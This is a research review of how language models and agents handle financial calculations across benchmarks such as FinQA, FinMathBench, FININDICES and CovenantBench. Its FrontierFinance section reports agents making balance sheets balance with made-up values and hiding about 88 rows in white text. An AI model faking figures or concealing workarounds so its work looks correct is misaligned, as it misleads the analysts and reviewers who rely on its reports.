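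In CIFQA, accuracy fell to 68.81% when the smaller Llama-8B replaced the 17B model. The functions were the same, so the additional errors must have come from the steps that the language model handled. CIFQA nevertheless reports an "arithmetic hallucination rate" of 31.19%, because it counts every wrong number as an arithmetic hallucination.

An engine is useful in large part because it settles which conventions to apply. When Parekh and colleagues switched off the rule for interest periods that cross a year boundary, which matters most around leap years, accuracy on the 25 affected queries dropped to 48%. A model that writes its own code has to get such a rule right each time. With an engine, an expert can write the rule once and others can inspect it, though a mistake in it would affect every answer that depends on it.

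Ko and colleagues provide the comparison that CIFQA lacks. They built a library of 250 formulas, each with tested code and a description of its inputs, and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without it on the 250 questions. The model scored 91.2% when it wrote its own programs and 96.8% when it could also read the four best-matching library entries. It scored 81.2% when it could only call the library's code and had to stop if a check failed. In that setting, it answered 84.0% of the questions and got 96.7% of those right, about the same accuracy as when it wrote programs with the formulas at hand. The scores in both library settings are inflated because the group built the library from the formulas behind the test questions.

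The group then cut the library to 50 formulas, which left 199 questions without a matching formula. The engine-based system declined 88.9% of these questions and answered 7.0% correctly, while the model that wrote its own programs answered 95.0% correctly. So on well-posed questions, fixed engines reduced coverage without improving accuracy. Their wrong answers came from choosing a similar but wrong formula, entering a wrong value or overlooking an ambiguity in the question.

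A live trial of *FinVeriQA*, which uses Python code to compute every figure it reports, shows the same limit more clearly. When asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, the system reported revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6%. The arithmetic was correct, but the figures came from a sample file about AMD, a rival chipmaker. The answer left out margins because the code only calculated changes in revenue.

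### Errors that survive execution

An interpreter stops a program when it reaches a misspelled command or a division by zero, but not when a result is financially wrong. *QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes code for trading strategies, therefore compares a strategy's returns and risks on past market data with those of an expert's version.

Seven kinds of error can occur in a program that runs normally. Suppose a company has revenue of $1,095 million and a cost of goods sold of $730 million, and its inventory rose from $180 million to $220 million over the year. An analyst wants inventory days based on the average balance. A correct program multiplies 365 by the average inventory of $200 million and divides by the cost of goods sold, which gives 100 days.

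| Error | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | Divides cost by average inventory, which gives yearly turnover | 3.65 |
| Sign | Copies the cost as −730 because the statement prints expenses in parentheses | −100 |
| Denominator | Divides by revenue instead of cost | 66.7 |
| Implicit constant | Assumes a year of 360 days | 98.6 |
| Scale | Takes inventory in thousands and cost in millions | 100,000 |
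| Rounding | Rounds turnover from 3.65 to 4 before dividing 365 by it | 91.3 |
| Accounting convention | Uses the closing inventory instead of the average | 110 |

A reviewer would probably catch −100 and 100,000, and perhaps 3.65. The other four results look like ordinary inventory days.

Wrong formulas seem to become more common as questions get harder. Tang and colleagues examined 80 failures of DeepSeek-R1's programs and found a wrong formula in 1 of 20 failures on easy questions and 14 of 40 on hard ones. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested models on credit card agreements and found that 70% of the errors reviewed for one model combined the right concept with a wrong formula or contract rule. For example, models treated fixed fees as balances that earn interest.

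The largest group of DeepSeek-R1's 80 failures is the 32 labelled "numerical calculation errors". The label covers errors in rounding, unit conversions, percentage formats and signs. These can occur even though an interpreter did the arithmetic, because it runs the program as written.

Signs cause particular trouble when a company moves from a loss to a profit. If a loss of $50 million becomes a profit of $25 million, the standard growth formula divides the $75 million improvement by −$50 million and returns −150%. The improvement then appears as a decline, even though the code implements the formula correctly.

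Constants are difficult because the document often doesn't state them. The reader has to know that a billion is a thousand million or that a year has four quarters. FINDER scored 54.76% on FinQA questions whose reference program contains a constant, about 20 points below its overall accuracy.

Inputs may already be rounded before the program runs. In the growth example, the managers gave 2024 revenue as $1.5 billion, which could mean anything from $1,450 million to $1,550 million. Growth to $1,650 million could then be between 6.5% and 13.8%, but a program that returns 10.00% doesn't show that range.

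Accounting conventions are the hardest to classify as errors, because more than one may be legitimate. Some analysts use closing inventory or a 360-day year, for example. Ko and colleagues asked their system for the cost of goods under the last-in, first-out method, which assumes that a company sells its newest stock first. Their library only had code for the opposite method, first-in, first-out, and the system declined to answer. If it had used that code, it would have returned a precise cost under the wrong method.

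## How accuracy falls as the work gets longer

The growth rate in the opening example takes three operations. A company valuation can take hundreds, and each one is another chance to use a wrong figure or formula.

The simplest way to estimate the effect is to assume that a tool gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the other steps. The chance of getting all n steps right is then pⁿ. A tool that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete ten steps correctly about 82% of the time, and fifty steps about 36% of the time. To get 95% of ten-step calculations right, it would need to get 99.5% of individual steps right.

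### Testing the rule on FinQA

Chen et al. and Khatuya et al. both broke down their FinQA results by the number of steps in the reference program. If we use a system's accuracy on one-step questions as p, the rule predicts its accuracy on questions that need more steps.

| System and questions | One step | Two steps, predicted | Two steps, actual | Three steps, predicted | Three or more, actual |
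|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 system, FinQA | 67.61% | 45.7% | 59.08% | 30.9% | 22.78% |
| FINDER, FinQA | 80.58% | 64.9% | 72.61% | 52.3% | 52.38% |
| FINDER, ConvFinQA | 84.17% | 70.8% | 78.79% | 59.6% | 72.73% |

On two-step questions, both systems did better than the rule predicts, by about 8 points for FINDER and 13 for the 2021 system. On longer questions, the 2021 system did worse than predicted. FINDER scored 52.38% on these, which matches the prediction for three-step programs, but the group also includes programs of four and five steps, for which the rule predicts 42% and 34%. About 8% of FinQA's programs have more than two steps, which would be only about 90 of the 1,147 test questions, so chance alone could move the score by ten points in either direction.

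Two-step results are better partly because several steps can depend on a single decision. Calculating a growth rate takes a subtraction and a division, but a model that recognizes that the question is about growth will normally get both right. If it misreads the question, it may well get both wrong.

Some failures, such as a missed fact or a wrong answer key, can happen only once per question, however many steps it has. If a system avoids all of them with probability a, its accuracy becomes a × pⁿ. FINDER's one-step and two-step results on FinQA fit this formula with a at 89% and p at 90%. The formula then predicts 65% accuracy for three steps and 53% for five, the most that FinQA allows. For the 2021 system, the same calculation gives 52% for three steps and 39% for five, but its actual accuracy on all questions longer than two steps was 23%. The number of steps can't explain a score that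 low, even if every one of those questions had five, so they must also have been harder in other ways.

Accuracy falls much more slowly on ConvFinQA, the conversational version of the task. Khatuya and colleagues included the earlier questions of each conversation in the prompt and think this helped the model work step by step. The answers to the earlier questions are often intermediate results needed for the last one, so a person has already done some of the planning.

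### What else changes with length

Unit conversion can make a question harder. The growth calculation in the opening example takes three steps instead of two only because one revenue figure is in billions. A breakdown by steps counts this as a longer question, although the added difficulty is in noticing the unit. Accuracy also varies with where the evidence is. FINDER scored 81.02% on questions that needed only the table, 68.26% on those that needed only the text and 63.29% on those that needed both. Questions that need both probably also tend to have longer programs.

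*Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning in Financial Document Question Answering* (Srivastava, Malik and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate these influences. It labels questions from four financial datasets by the number of arithmetic steps and, separately, by the kind of mathematics involved. For some datasets it also records each table's size, how deeply its headings are nested and how many of its cells are empty. With labels like these, a tester can compare long and short questions that use similar tables, if the test has enough of each.

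In long working sessions, accuracy can also fall because the model has more to keep track of. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, found that accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first. Agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, were fairly good at setting up an analysis but worse at updating it, trying out a hypothetical change or going back to an earlier version. An analyst does all three when testing a higher tax rate and then returning to the original forecast. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) similarly found that the risk of failure per step rises as a task goes on, so a projection that assumes a constant risk is too optimistic.

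Errors can also make a run longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. If a tester sorts runs by their actual length, the long ones will therefore look less accurate even when the tasks were equally hard.

### FinMathBench: joining questions together

A cleaner test is to join questions of known difficulty into longer ones, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *FinMathBench*. They collected 148 formulas from accounting, insurance, banking and other areas of finance, and had a language model write 424 questions that each need one formula. Experts checked the questions and corrected the 5% with errors. A program then linked the questions into chains, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. This produced 271 questions with two formulas, 194 with three and 57 with four, all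 in Chinese.

The group tested 40 models with both chain-of-thought and program-of-thought. The last column of the table applies the pⁿ rule to each model's one-formula score.

| Model and method | One formula | Two | Three | Four | Four, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 72.9% | 51.3% | 46.9% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, program-of-thought | 81.8% | 57.6% | 41.2% | 19.3% | 44.8% |
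| Gemini 2.5 Pro, chain-of-thought | 88.4% | 77.0% | 69.6% | 42.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, program-of-thought | 89.6% | 82.7% | 79.4% | 54.4% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, program-of-thought | 87.0% | 73.8% | 65.5% | 56.1% | 57.3% |

The rule works much better here than on FinQA, at least for OpenAI's o3-mini, whose scores stay within about two points of the prediction at every length. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to the prediction or above it on two and three formulas, but well below it on four with both methods. There were only 57 four-formula questions, so a score near 50% could be off by 13 points in either direction, and part of Gemini's drop may be due to chance. GPT-4o's low scores on four formulas are harder to attribute to chance.

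Using program-of-thought, GPT-4o failed about 114 of the 194 three-formula questions. In 58 of these, it had solved all three parts correctly when they were separate questions. The group found 64 errors in these 58 answers: 34 wrong formulas, 18 wrong values picked from the longer text, 9 mishandled units and 3 syntax errors in the code. These errors suggest that joining the parts made it harder for the model to choose the right formulas and figures. Some of the failures may be due to chance, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

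Poor direct calculation is the first of three general flaws identified in the study, and it matters more as questions get longer. Across the 40 models, average accuracy was about a fifth lower with chain-of-thought than with program-of-thought on questions with one formula, and almost half lower on those with four.

The second flaw is a bias toward the quantity people usually solve for. Models are better at calculating the payment on a loan than at working backward from the payment to the loan's term. All 40 models were less accurate in the less common direction when they used chain-of-thought, and 32 of them were also less accurate when they used program-of-thought.

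The third is a tendency to "correct" unusual values. One question gave a fund's subscription fee as 0.1089, or 10.89%, which is possible but far above the usual range of 0% to 5%. Of the 34 models that mentioned the fee, 11 changed it to 0.1089%. In another question, 14 of 36 models turned a stock turnover rate of 141% into 1.41%. A check for implausible numbers would probably miss this kind of scale error, because the altered value looks more normal than the real one. The error is also most likely when a company or market is in trouble and its figures really are extreme.

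### FAITH: lookups and calculations in real filings

Unlike FinMathBench, *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from filings, using the management discussion sections of 10-Ks from 453 large US companies. The researchers hid one number in a sentence and asked the model to restore it from the section's tables and the neighboring sentences. Some of the 2,406 hidden numbers only had to be copied from a table. Others required comparing one measure across periods, calculating from two measures, or doing a longer calculation from three or more.

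GPT-4.1 restored 91.1% of the numbers it could look up, 77.8% of those it had to calculate from two measures and 30.0% of those that needed longer calculations. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 97.0% on lookups to 80.0% on longer calculations. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 91.8% to 90.0%, and did best on calculations from two measures, at 96.3%.

The scores on the longest calculations come from only ten numbers, and the gap between Gemini and Claude is one answer. A smaller, hand-labeled set adds eight more numbers. Of all eighteen, Gemini got 15 right, Claude 11 and GPT-4.1 6. These results suggest that long calculations were harder for GPT-4.1, but eighteen numbers are too few to estimate a failure rate. The test may also be too easy, because the main set kept a number only if these same three models all agreed that the filing contained enough information to restore it.

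Later papers don't always report these results accurately. Panda (2026) writes in *FINVERBENCH* that top models in FAITH fell from 95.6% on lookups to near 0% on the longest calculations. But 95.6% is Claude Sonnet 4's overall score, and only much weaker models scored near zero.

Weaker models also had trouble with numbers that needed no calculation. Llama-3.3-70B scored 34.7% on these lookups, lower than its 53.3% on calculations from two measures. It often found the right number but left out its scale, for example by writing "$150" for "$150 million". Fixing this error would have raised its accuracy on the numbers from 37.0% to 57.7%.

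In one of FAITH's longer calculations, an investment fund had bought 90% of a venture, which in turn bought a shopping center for $62.1 million. The hidden number was the price the fund paid for its share. A table listed $7.2 million of debt for an ownership share of 18.1%, which implies total debt of about $40 million. Subtracting this from the purchase price leaves about $22 million, and 90% of that is about $20 million, in line with the $20.2 million in the filing. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the full $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. Their multiplication was correct, but they skipped the two steps that account for the debt. The pⁿ rule doesn't cover this kind of error because it assumes that the model has already chosen the right steps.

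### FININDICES: one ratio or a whole table

Analysts often want a table of ratios for several periods rather than a single number. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called FININDICES to compare the two tasks. It draws on the complete financial statements of 829 listed companies and covers 384 financial measures. The average input is about 16,000 tokens.

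Some questions require one value, and others require a table of 7.75 values on average. A model gets credit for a table only if every value is right. The researchers also ran each version with and without the formulas.

| Model | One value, formula given | Table, formulas given | One value, no formula | Table, no formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 70.7% | 64.9% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 38.9% |
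| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 66.9% | 60.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5% | 72.8% | 58.2% | 34.0% |

Tong and colleagues call the drop in accuracy from single values to tables a "structural bottleneck", in which producing a large table reduces a model's capacity to reason. They report that models which calculated an index correctly on its own took figures from a neighboring column when filling in a table. Models also replaced proper accounting adjustments with simple sums of items whose names seemed to fit.

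The models do make these errors, but the scores alone are weak evidence of a bottleneck. If every value in a table were a separate problem as hard as a single-value question, then under the pⁿ rule Gemini 3.1 Pro would complete about 17% of the tables with formulas given, but it completed 71%. Values in the same table share formulas and source figures, so a model that gets one right is likely to get others right. Because one wrong value fails the whole table, a model could fill in 96% of all values correctly and still fail 30% of the tables.

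Taking away the formulas lowered accuracy more than asking for a table did. Many of the formulas involve choosing time periods. A Chinese half-year report gives totals since January, for example, so operating costs for the twelve months to June 2025 are the total for the first half of 2025, plus all of 2024, minus the first half of 2024. The arithmetic is easy, but the model has to know to use three reports and ignore the quarterly ones beside them. Even with a formula, the model may have to work out which items to include. One formula subtracts liabilities that bear no interest, but the balance sheet doesn't label them as such.

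Specialized training in finance did not prevent these errors. Fin-R1, a small finance model, did best on one type of question in the filing-search tests described earlier. Here it got 10.9% of the single values right when given the formulas and completed none of the tables.

The scores in the table above come from the expert-checked part of FININDICES. On a similar set that experts had not checked, Gemini 3.1 Pro with formulas scored 69.1% on single values and 26.6% on tables. Wrong reference answers are a plausible cause. Like a model's errors, they add up, since a table with eight reference values has eight chances to contain a wrong one.

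### FrontierFinance: building a complete financial model

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can complete an analyst's task from start to finish. The agent has to find a company's filings and build a working spreadsheet that projects the company's results, values the business or assesses a deal. The 25 tasks are of five kinds, including mergers and leveraged buyouts (where an investor buys a company largely with borrowed money).

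Finance professionals wrote scoring guides with up to 140 criteria per task. Mistakes that would take a person longer to fix lose more points. A submission must also pass an initial check, which it fails if it uses improper sources, takes data from the wrong fiscal period or contains fixed numbers but no formulas. Most of the score is partial credit, so one wrong cell doesn't reduce it to zero, whereas it would in FININDICES.

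Experts graded ten of the tasks. Human analysts averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. The analysts took 18.3 hours per task and the agents about an hour or less. GPT-5.4 outscored the analyst on three of the ten tasks, and nearly half of its average shortfall came from one task, modeling the cloud company Rackspace. With so few tasks, the six-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the analysts could be due to chance.

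The experts also judged whether it would be quicker to fix each spreadsheet or to start again. They would have started again on one of the analysts' ten spreadsheets, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Claude Opus 4.6's. This judgment may matter more to a finance team than the average score, because a spreadsheet that earns most of the points is of little use if fixing the rest takes longer than starting again.

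The agents found and summarized information well but struggled to keep many linked calculations consistent. They connected projections to the wrong periods and combined unrelated quantities in one formula. Neither agent could correctly build circular calculations, in which, for example, interest depends on debt and debt depends on the cash left after paying interest. Some balance sheets balanced only because an agent had inserted made-up values. One agent built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a standard spreadsheet function. The analysts' spreadsheets worked properly, but some of their forecasts were simplistic, for example applying the same growth rate every year without explanation.

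Krumdick and colleagues also had an AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score all 25 tasks with the same guides. Its scores were consistently higher than the experts' and much higher on average, at 87.5% for GPT-5.4 and 83.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Where current models stand

Several of these figures are now too low for current tools. GPT-4o's 14.0% on four-formula questions was already outdated when FinMathBench appeared, since o3-mini reached 56.1% on the same questions by writing code. The 22.78% on long FinQA programs is even older, from a 2021 system. Results on whole tasks may become outdated just as quickly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. FrontierFinance's comparison with analysts, from April 2026, predates GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude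 Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

Those newer models appear in Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, which ranks agents on the work of a financial analyst. Tong and colleagues describe the original version as a research task in which agents use tools such as web search, the SEC's filing database and Python. On November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 69.47%, so even the best agent failed about three in ten tasks. Gemini 4 Neon followed with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%.

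The top twenty models scored within seven points of one another, although their costs differed widely. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 67.54% at $0.18 per test, while Claude Fable 5.2 cost $4.83 per test. Longer runs didn't bring higher scores either. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 33 minutes per test, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about three and a half.

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked 27th, with 60.75%. But it ranked first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which compared models on 206 expert tasks from eleven fields, including finance. A model's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on financial research.

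Complete pieces of professional work are still difficult for models outside finance, too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

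## What a narrow set of operations leaves untested

A test score only covers the kinds of calculation the test includes. FinQA consists mostly of ratios and percentage changes, so a model can do well on it and still be unreliable on compound growth, loan conditions or rates of return.

### FinQA's ten operations

Chen and colleagues chose ten operations after consulting financial experts. Six work on individual numbers: add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise to a power, and check whether one number is greater than another. The other four find the sum, average, maximum or minimum of a table row. The annotators used basic arithmetic almost entirely.

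| Operation | Share of operations in FinQA's programs |
|---|---|
| Divide | 45.29% |
| Subtract | 28.20% |
| Add | 14.98% |
| Multiply | 5.82% |
| The other six together | 5.71% |

The programs are also short. One-step programs make up 59.10% of the total and two-step programs 32.71%. None has more than five steps, the most an annotator could enter. Chen and colleagues also excluded tables with complex layouts and pages with several tables, which ruled out many calculations that combine figures from different tables.

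Ratios and percentage changes dominate partly because analysts use them so often. Dividing profit by revenue, for example, makes a large company comparable with a small one. A ratio takes one division, and a percentage change takes a subtraction and a division. The way the group collected its questions probably added to the imbalance. The annotators saw only one page at a time, and their pay of about $2 a question, or $35 an hour, implies roughly three and a half minutes per question, including the program and the evidence. In that time, an annotator could ask for a growth rate but not set up a valuation.

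Knowing only that division is common helps a model little. Chen and colleagues tried a simple program that took the first number from each of the two sentences that best matched the question, then divided one by the other. It got 1.01% of the answers right.

### How an average hides a weak spot

A test's overall accuracy is a weighted average. Suppose wₖ is the share of questions of kind k, and aₖ is the model's accuracy on them. Overall accuracy A is then

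```
A = Σ wₖ aₖ      (the shares wₖ add up to 1)
```

The previous section gave the 2021 system's FinQA scores for questions with one, two and more than two steps. Weighting those scores by the shares given above produces 61.1%, almost exactly the reported 61.24%. The 22.78% score on questions with more than two steps barely affects the total because they are only 8% of the test. If the shares of one-step questions and these longer ones were swapped, the same system would score 38.3%.

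Now suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when they need only the four common operations, but 40% when they need a rarer one:

```
FinQA-like test:       0.943 × 95% + 0.057 × 40% = 91.9%
40% rare operations:   0.600 × 95% + 0.400 × 40% = 73.0%
```

A finance team could buy this tool for its 92% score and get 73% on its own work with the same model. The team could not easily foresee this from the headline score, because the model would still score 89.6% on the FinQA-like test even if it failed every question with a rare operation.

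This calculation treats shares of operations as shares of questions, which isn't quite right because a question can use more than one operation. The Garmin question described earlier, for example, uses two divisions, so it counts twice. FinQA's programs average about one and a half operations, so rare operations could appear in up to about 9% of the questions. That would lower the first score from 92% to about 90%, and the problem would still be nearly as hard to notice.

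A model can also be weak at a common calculation. Mistral-7B, the small model that got 29 of 100 short calculations right in *FinVeriQA*, scored 75% on earnings per share and 67% on percentages of a total. But it scored 0% on gross margin and on changes from the previous quarter or year, which are among the figures people most often want. Ministral 3 8B, a newer model, averaged 72% but scored below 50% on percentage changes that took several steps. Whenever it got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign. Each type of calculation had only about a dozen questions, so the percentages for each type are rough.

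### What filings and valuations also require

Some calculations are rare in FinQA because the annotators seldom chose them. Others don't fit its notation or its single-page format at all.

| Calculation | Example | In FinQA |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Revenue rises from $1,200 million to $1,650 million in three years, or 11.2% a year | Possible in four steps |
| Weighted average | A company owes $900 million at 4% and $100 million at 9%, an average rate of 4.5% | Possible in five steps, but a third loan would exceed the limit |
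| Conditional rule | Debt may be 3.5 times earnings until June and 3.0 times after that | No operation selects the limit that applies |
| Multi-period aggregation | Fourth-quarter revenue is the annual total minus the total for the first nine months | One subtraction, but the figures are usually in two filings |
| Solving for an unknown rate | An investor pays $1,000 million and receives $300 million, $400 million and $600 million over three years, a return of 12.7% a year | No operation searches for a rate |
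| Reconciliation | Opening cash plus the year's cash flows comes to $275 million, but the balance sheet shows $271 million | A subtraction finds the gap, but not the item that explains it |

Each example with a rate has a shortcut that gives a plausible wrong answer. Dividing total revenue growth of 37.5% by three years gives 12.5% a year, which ignores compounding. A simple average of the two interest rates is 6.5%, although 90% of the debt costs only 4%. The investor's total profit of 30% comes to 10% a year only if you ignore the timing of the payments.

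The return of 12.7% is the rate r that satisfies this equation:

```
1,000 = 300/(1 + r) + 400/(1 + r)² + 600/(1 + r)³
```

A program normally solves the equation by trying different rates until the two sides match. Python can do this easily, so a model that writes Python isn't limited by FinQA's notation. But a high FinQA score doesn't show whether the model would set up the equation correctly.

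### FinanceReasoning: a wider range of formulas

Tang and colleagues built FinanceReasoning, the test used earlier to compare code with words, partly because existing tests had too few hard problems. Of its 2,238 problems, 1,330 come from four older collections, which they checked and revised. (The paper also gives the 1,330 figure as 1,420, which doesn't fit the total.) The largest of these collections is a version of FinQA with Python solutions.

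The other 908 problems are new. The group collected 6,138 articles from Investopedia, an online financial encyclopedia, and had GPT-4o turn the calculations in them into Python functions. After experts corrected these, the library contained 3,133 functions, or 3,313 according to one of the paper's tables. GPT-4o then drafted problems from 1,250 of the functions, mostly the more complex ones. Eight graduate students and two holders of the CFA, a professional qualification in investment analysis, helped check the results.

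In one problem, a hedge fund starts with $120 million and earns 35%. It charges a management fee of 2% of the year-end value, then an incentive fee of 20% on whatever is left above a 5% return. The fund grows to $162 million, and the management fee is $3.24 million, which leaves $158.76 million. That is $32.76 million above the $126 million threshold, so the incentive fee is about $6.55 million and the investors' net return is $32.21 million. A model that leaves out the 5% threshold gets $31.01 million, even if all its arithmetic is correct.

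Tang and colleagues graded the problems with a formula based on their Python solutions:

```
difficulty = ln(operators) + ln(lines of code + pairs of parentheses)
```

The three levels differ much more in length than in how accurately models solved them with program-of-thought.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,000 | 1,000 | 238 |
| Operators per problem | 1.77 | 3.79 | 10.12 |
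| Lines of code per problem | 3.13 | 4.27 | 9.49 |
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 87.9% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 88.2% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% |

OpenAI's o1 did best on the hard problems, with 89.1%. The group didn't run it with code on the other two levels.

GPT-4o scored 83.6% on the hard problems, compared with the 48% or so that its score on the easy problems would predict if every operator carried the same independent risk of error. So these models could handle many more operations than FinQA requires, at least when the problem contained everything they needed. Tang and colleagues say they deliberately supplied all the necessary information, which makes the scores an upper bound for work on real filings.

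The difficulty formula also doesn't account for whether a calculation is unusual, so it rates a long sum of familiar items as hard and an obscure ratio with one division as easy.

The group also measured breadth by checking how many of the encyclopedia's financial calculations appeared in each test. FinanceReasoning covered 67.8% and the collection based on FinQA covered 45.7%. FinanceReasoning had an advantage because many of its problems came from that encyclopedia. The FinQA collection's coverage is surprisingly high for such a narrow set of operations, but a single division can express a profit margin, a debt ratio or a tax rate. A test can therefore cover many financial terms while repeating the same few operations.

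Tang and colleagues also tried to improve the models' results on the hard problems. Giving GPT-4o ten passages from encyclopedia articles slightly lowered its accuracy, from 83.2% to 81.9%. Giving it three functions from the library raised its accuracy to 90.8%, or to 91.6% when a model also wrote the search queries and selected the most useful functions. DeepSeek-R1, reasoning in words, improved less, from 83.2% to 87.0%. As with Ko and colleagues' library, the gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because about two-thirds of the hard problems were new ones that GPT-4o had written from functions in the same library.

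In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1 planned the solution and a second model turned the plan into code, ignoring any numbers DeepSeek-R1 had calculated. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the programmer, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.8%, and the pair corrected 91.7% of DeepSeek-R1's calculation errors. But DeepSeek-R1 reached 85.3% when it wrote its own code, so using a second model solved only about six more of the 238 problems.

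### CreditCardQA: rules with conditions

The question in the hedge fund problem states the condition, but contracts often put conditions and exceptions apart from the main rule. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* introduced CreditCardQA to test this, with 1,800 questions about real card agreements that average almost 9,000 words. People with finance and machine-learning backgrounds wrote the questions.

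One agreement sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater. But if the balance is under $15, the customer owes the whole balance. The minimum is $40 on a balance of $2,000, $15 on a balance of $500 and $10 on a balance of $10. Overdue amounts and spending above the credit limit are added to this. The arithmetic is easy, but a model that applies the 2% rule every time gets two of the three wrong.

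Other questions require working backward. One customer will have $200 in 15 days and wants to know how much cash they can withdraw now and repay in full then. The card charges a 5% fee and 29.24% annual interest, so the solution divides $200 by 1.05 for the fee and by about 1.012 for the interest, which gives $188. This takes eight steps in FinQA-style notation, three more than FinQA allows.

With program-of-thought, the three best of eleven models scored about 79% when answers could be off by 5%, and about 72% when they could be off by 0.2%. These models were GPT-OSS-120B (an open model from OpenAI), Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5. The weakest model scored 71.6% at the wider margin. The small gap between the best and weakest models could mean that stronger models share the same weakness, but ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key would also lower every model's score.

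The researchers examined 50 of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers, some of which had more than one kind of error. Thirty-five had the wrong formulas or contract rules described earlier, and 27 answers missed conditions. Nine included unnecessary steps, such as applying a penalty rate that nothing had triggered. Only seven had errors in arithmetic or in counting days.

They also used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a question changed GPT-OSS-120B's odds of a right answer, with the others held constant. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

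| Feature of the question | Change in the odds of a right answer |
|---|---|
| Comparing two values | 74% lower |
| Branching (if one thing, then another) | 45% lower |
| Dollar amounts | 39% lower |
| Each additional step | 39% higher |
| Raising to a power | No clear effect |
| Taking a maximum or minimum | No clear effect |

If the model had an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, adding a comparison would lower that chance to about 51%. The effect of additional steps is more surprising, because accuracy usually falls as calculations get longer. The researchers think a question with several steps often makes the model apply each condition explicitly. Another possibility is that long questions in other tests are hard partly because they contain more decisions.

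Some of the penalty for comparisons may come from the answer format, even though the researchers reviewed ambiguous cases by hand. About a fifth of the answers are categories, such as whether a fixed fee or a percentage applies, and these are harder to grade automatically than numbers. The regression also covers only one model and explains a modest part of the variation in its results.

Search can make conditional rules harder to apply. On a sample of 140 questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 85.5% when given the complete agreement and 80.1% when given eight retrieved passages. The passages sometimes left out an exception or a condition from another section.

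### CovenantBench: from checking a limit to solving for it

Companies' loan agreements contain similar rules, called covenants, and lenders check them every quarter. Suppose a covenant limits debt to 3.0 times annual earnings, and a borrower has debt of $270 million and earnings of $100 million. The ratio is 2.7, so the borrower complies. A lender also wants to know how close the borrower is to the limit. With debt unchanged, earnings could fall by 10%, to $90 million, before a breach. This 10% is the earnings cushion. With earnings unchanged, debt could rise by $30 million, which is the borrower's debt capacity.

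Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, turned these into three types of question about 143 covenants from agreements filed with the SEC. They made up the borrowers' figures so that some were comfortably within the limit and others were close to it or in breach. Their collection, CovenantBench, has 2,527 questions.

| Model | Complies or not | Earnings cushion | Debt capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 86.6% | 34.1% | 60.4% |
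| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.6% | 67.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 92.4% | 75.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.5% | 87.5% | 84.3% |

A tester who only asked whether borrowers complied would find little difference between these models, but the smallest was much worse at calculating the cushion from the same covenant and figures. The difference was greatest when the borrower had broken the covenant. Llama-3.3-70B recognized the breach in 83.2% of those cases but correctly calculated the shortfall in only 27.5%.

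Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, answered 97.0% of all questions correctly. This is good evidence that the weakness isn't permanent, although the test favors that model. Hall and Eiers created the answer key by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B interpret each covenant independently and keeping only the covenants on which the two agreed. That removed many of the clauses that either model was likely to misread.

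Even this test missed some conditions. In the main part of their study, Hall and Eiers trained small models to translate each covenant into a logical formula, which a solver then applied to the borrower's figures. Over three training runs, 397 formulas gave the right answer for every set of figures in the test, but the solver proved that 50 of them were wrong in other cases. Of those 50, 47 applied a covenant before it took effect, and no question in the test used a date that early.

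### Specialized finance and larger tables

Models that score well on ordinary finance questions can do worse on more specialized calculations. QuantEval, from Kang and colleagues, includes 855 calculation questions on subjects such as option pricing, risk measures and portfolio choice. GPT-5 scored 83.9% on its financial knowledge questions but only 55.0% on these calculations, compared with 89.05% for human experts. The models reasoned in words and made arithmetic mistakes, so letting them run code would probably have narrowed the gap.

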